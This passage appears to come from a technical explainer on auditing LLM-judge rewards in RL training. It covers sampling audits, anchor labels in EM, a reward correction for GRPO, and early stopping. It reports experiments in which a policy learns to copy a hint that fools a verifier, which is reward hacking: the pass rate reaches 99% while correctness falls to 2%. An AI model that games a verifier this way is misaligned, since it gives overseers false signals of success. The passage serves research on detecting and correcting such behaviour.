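A rougher audit takes much less work. In the exact case described earlier, training raised the share of correct responses to 89% and cut the judge's specificity from 0.90 to 0.10. A random sample of 100 responses would contain about 11 wrong ones. The judge would pass about one of these if its specificity were still 0.90, and about ten if it had fallen to 0.10.

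Checking only the responses with the highest rewards can take even fewer labels. In the earlier example, the refitted model gave a response that passed all three judges a 0.9998 probability of being correct, when the true figure was 0.41. Of ten such responses, about six would be wrong, and the chance that none would be is about one in 7,000. A sample this small can easily miss a less common error, though. If 10% of these responses were wrong, ten labels would find no errors 35% of the time. Some labels could also go to known weaknesses in the judges, since *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that the judge errors a policy will exploit first can be predicted before training.

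Labels on highly rewarded responses show how often a high reward is wrong, but they don't give the judge's specificity, which also depends on the wrong responses it failed. To estimate that, the developer has to label some failed responses too and give each label a weight of one divided by its chance of selection. Suppose a judge passes 800 of 1,000 responses:

| | Responses | Labelled | Weight | Found wrong | Estimated number wrong |
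|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 800 | 200 | 4 | 30 | 120 |
| Failed | 200 | 20 | 10 | 18 | 180 |

A plain count gives a specificity of 18/48 = 0.38, while the weighted estimate is 180/300 = 0.60. Moya and colleagues warn that a small chance of selection produces large weights, which make the estimates noisy, and that the method gives no information about passed responses that had no chance of selection.

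### Using anchor labels in EM

The developer can also put anchor labels directly into the Dawid-Skene model. In the E-step, a response labelled correct gets a posterior of 1 and one labelled wrong gets 0, whatever the judges decided. EM calculates the other posteriors as usual, and the M-step doesn't change. If the developer used only the verdicts to choose which responses to label, and the model's assumptions hold, this version of EM needs no selection weights, because it also uses the unlabelled responses.

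Very few labels are enough to rule out the mirror solution, which swaps "correct" and "wrong". For judges A, B and C in the original EM example, a response that all three pass is correct with probability 0.95 under the right solution and 0.05 under the mirror one. If an expert confirms that one such response is correct, the odds of the right solution over the mirror one are multiplied by 18. A second confirmation raises the factor to 324.

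Labels are much less effective when the model's assumptions are wrong, because the unlabelled responses outnumber them. Suppose that a batch of 1,024 responses contains the flaw that fools all three judges, and an expert labels 50 of them at random, 20 correct and 30 wrong:

| | EM without labels | EM with 50 fixed labels | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct responses | 88% | 75% | 40% |
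| Specificity of each judge | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.22 |

The 50 labels alone give the right share, 40%, but EM moves only about a quarter of the way towards it. The model fits the other 974 responses best when it counts flawed responses as correct, and those responses outweigh the labelled ones. A developer could multiply the labelled responses' contribution to the likelihood by 20 to give the two groups about equal weight, but the estimates would then depend more on chance variation in the 50 labels. A large gap between the labelled share and EM's share is a useful warning that the model doesn't fit.

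### Refit, correct the reward or stop?

Once an audit finds a problem, a developer can refit the judges' rates on the current policy. With enough labels, this works even when two of three judges miss a flaw, but it can't remove the reward for a flaw that all of them miss. At the true specificity of 0.22, a pass multiplies the odds that a response is correct by only 1.15, but responses with the flaw pass more often than correct ones, so they still earn a higher reward on average.

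Another option is to use the labels to correct the reward itself. Let $r_i$ be the reward from the judges and $y_i$ the true label, and let $z_i$ be 1 if an expert audits the response and 0 otherwise. If $\rho$ is the probability of an audit, the corrected reward is

$$\tilde r_i = r_i + \frac{z_i}{\rho}(y_i - r_i)$$

The average of the corrected reward over the random choice of audits is exactly $y_i$. If the developer audits a quarter of responses, a wrong response that every judge passes earns 1 if it isn't audited and 1 − 4 = −3 if it is, so its average reward is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−3) = 0.

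Standard GRPO undoes part of this correction because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the extra weight meant to make up for unaudited errors. If one response in a group of 16 has a reward of −3 and the others have 1, its advantage is −3.9. If only 1% of responses were audited, the reward for an audited error would be −99, but its advantage would still be −3.9.

Moya and colleagues therefore keep the correction separate from GRPO. They use the audited errors to estimate the update direction that would make wrong passes more likely, and subtract it from the GRPO update. Their main version also removes any part of the correction that would change the overall pass rate. Because the verifier in their setting passes every correct response, any fall in wrong passes must then come with an equal rise in correct responses.

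For a continuous version of training, they prove a bound on the share $h$ of passed responses that are wrong:

$$h(t) \le e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\,h(0) + \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\left(1-e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the size of the correction, $\kappa$ is how effectively it acts on wrong passes, and $D$ is a limit on how strongly the reward pushes the policy towards them. The first term shrinks to zero, but the second remains as long as that push continues. The theorem requires audits to cover every wrong pass the policy produces, although partial coverage can work if the audited errors affect the policy similarly enough to the unaudited ones.

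In the experiment, Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, had to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last pair of the 12-digit answer. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last pair but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the full reward. Moya and colleagues trained the policy for 20 rounds of 16 responses and repeated each run with five random seeds:

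| Training | Passed responses audited | Pass rate | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | – | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO alone | none | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| With the main correction | all | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| With the main correction | a quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| With the simpler correction | a quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% |

The simpler correction, which doesn't protect the pass rate, did about as well as the main version in the end. With full audits, the main version learned faster, reaching 85% correct after five rounds compared with 66% for the simpler correction.

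Moya and colleagues audited a quarter of passed responses, which took only 72 labels per run because each run produced just 320 responses. At the same rate, 100 updates with 1,024 responses each would need about 25,000 labels if nearly all responses passed. They also scaled each correction to be at least as large as the GRPO update, so the policy may have learned more from the labels than from the verifier. Training on the audit labels alone would show how much the verifier contributed.

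The task was also easy to correct, because one kind of error dominated and the audits were always right. With LLM judges, a policy can switch to a new error that earlier audits never covered. Judges also reject correct responses, and an audit of passed responses can't find those mistakes. Moya and colleagues' guarantee then fails, because the share of correct responses can drop even while wrong passes become rarer. RLME remained nearly stable with answers shown on only 1% of prompts, but its logarithmic reward penalized each caught error heavily.

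Stopping early is the simplest remedy, because the developer only has to measure the policy's accuracy at intervals and keep the best version. This would have preserved most of the gain in the RLME panel run, but Zhou's runs had hardly any gain to preserve. Comparing versions also takes many labels. If one version is right 80% of the time and another 75%, the developer needs about 530 labels on each just to bring the margin of error on the difference down to five points.

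The audits also have to be frequent. In Wang's runs, the judges' false positive rates rose substantially within 50 steps on average, so an audit every 100 steps could come too late. Labelling ten unanimous passes every 25 steps would take only 100 labels over 250 steps. A developer could pause training whenever two or more of the ten are wrong, and run a larger audit only then.
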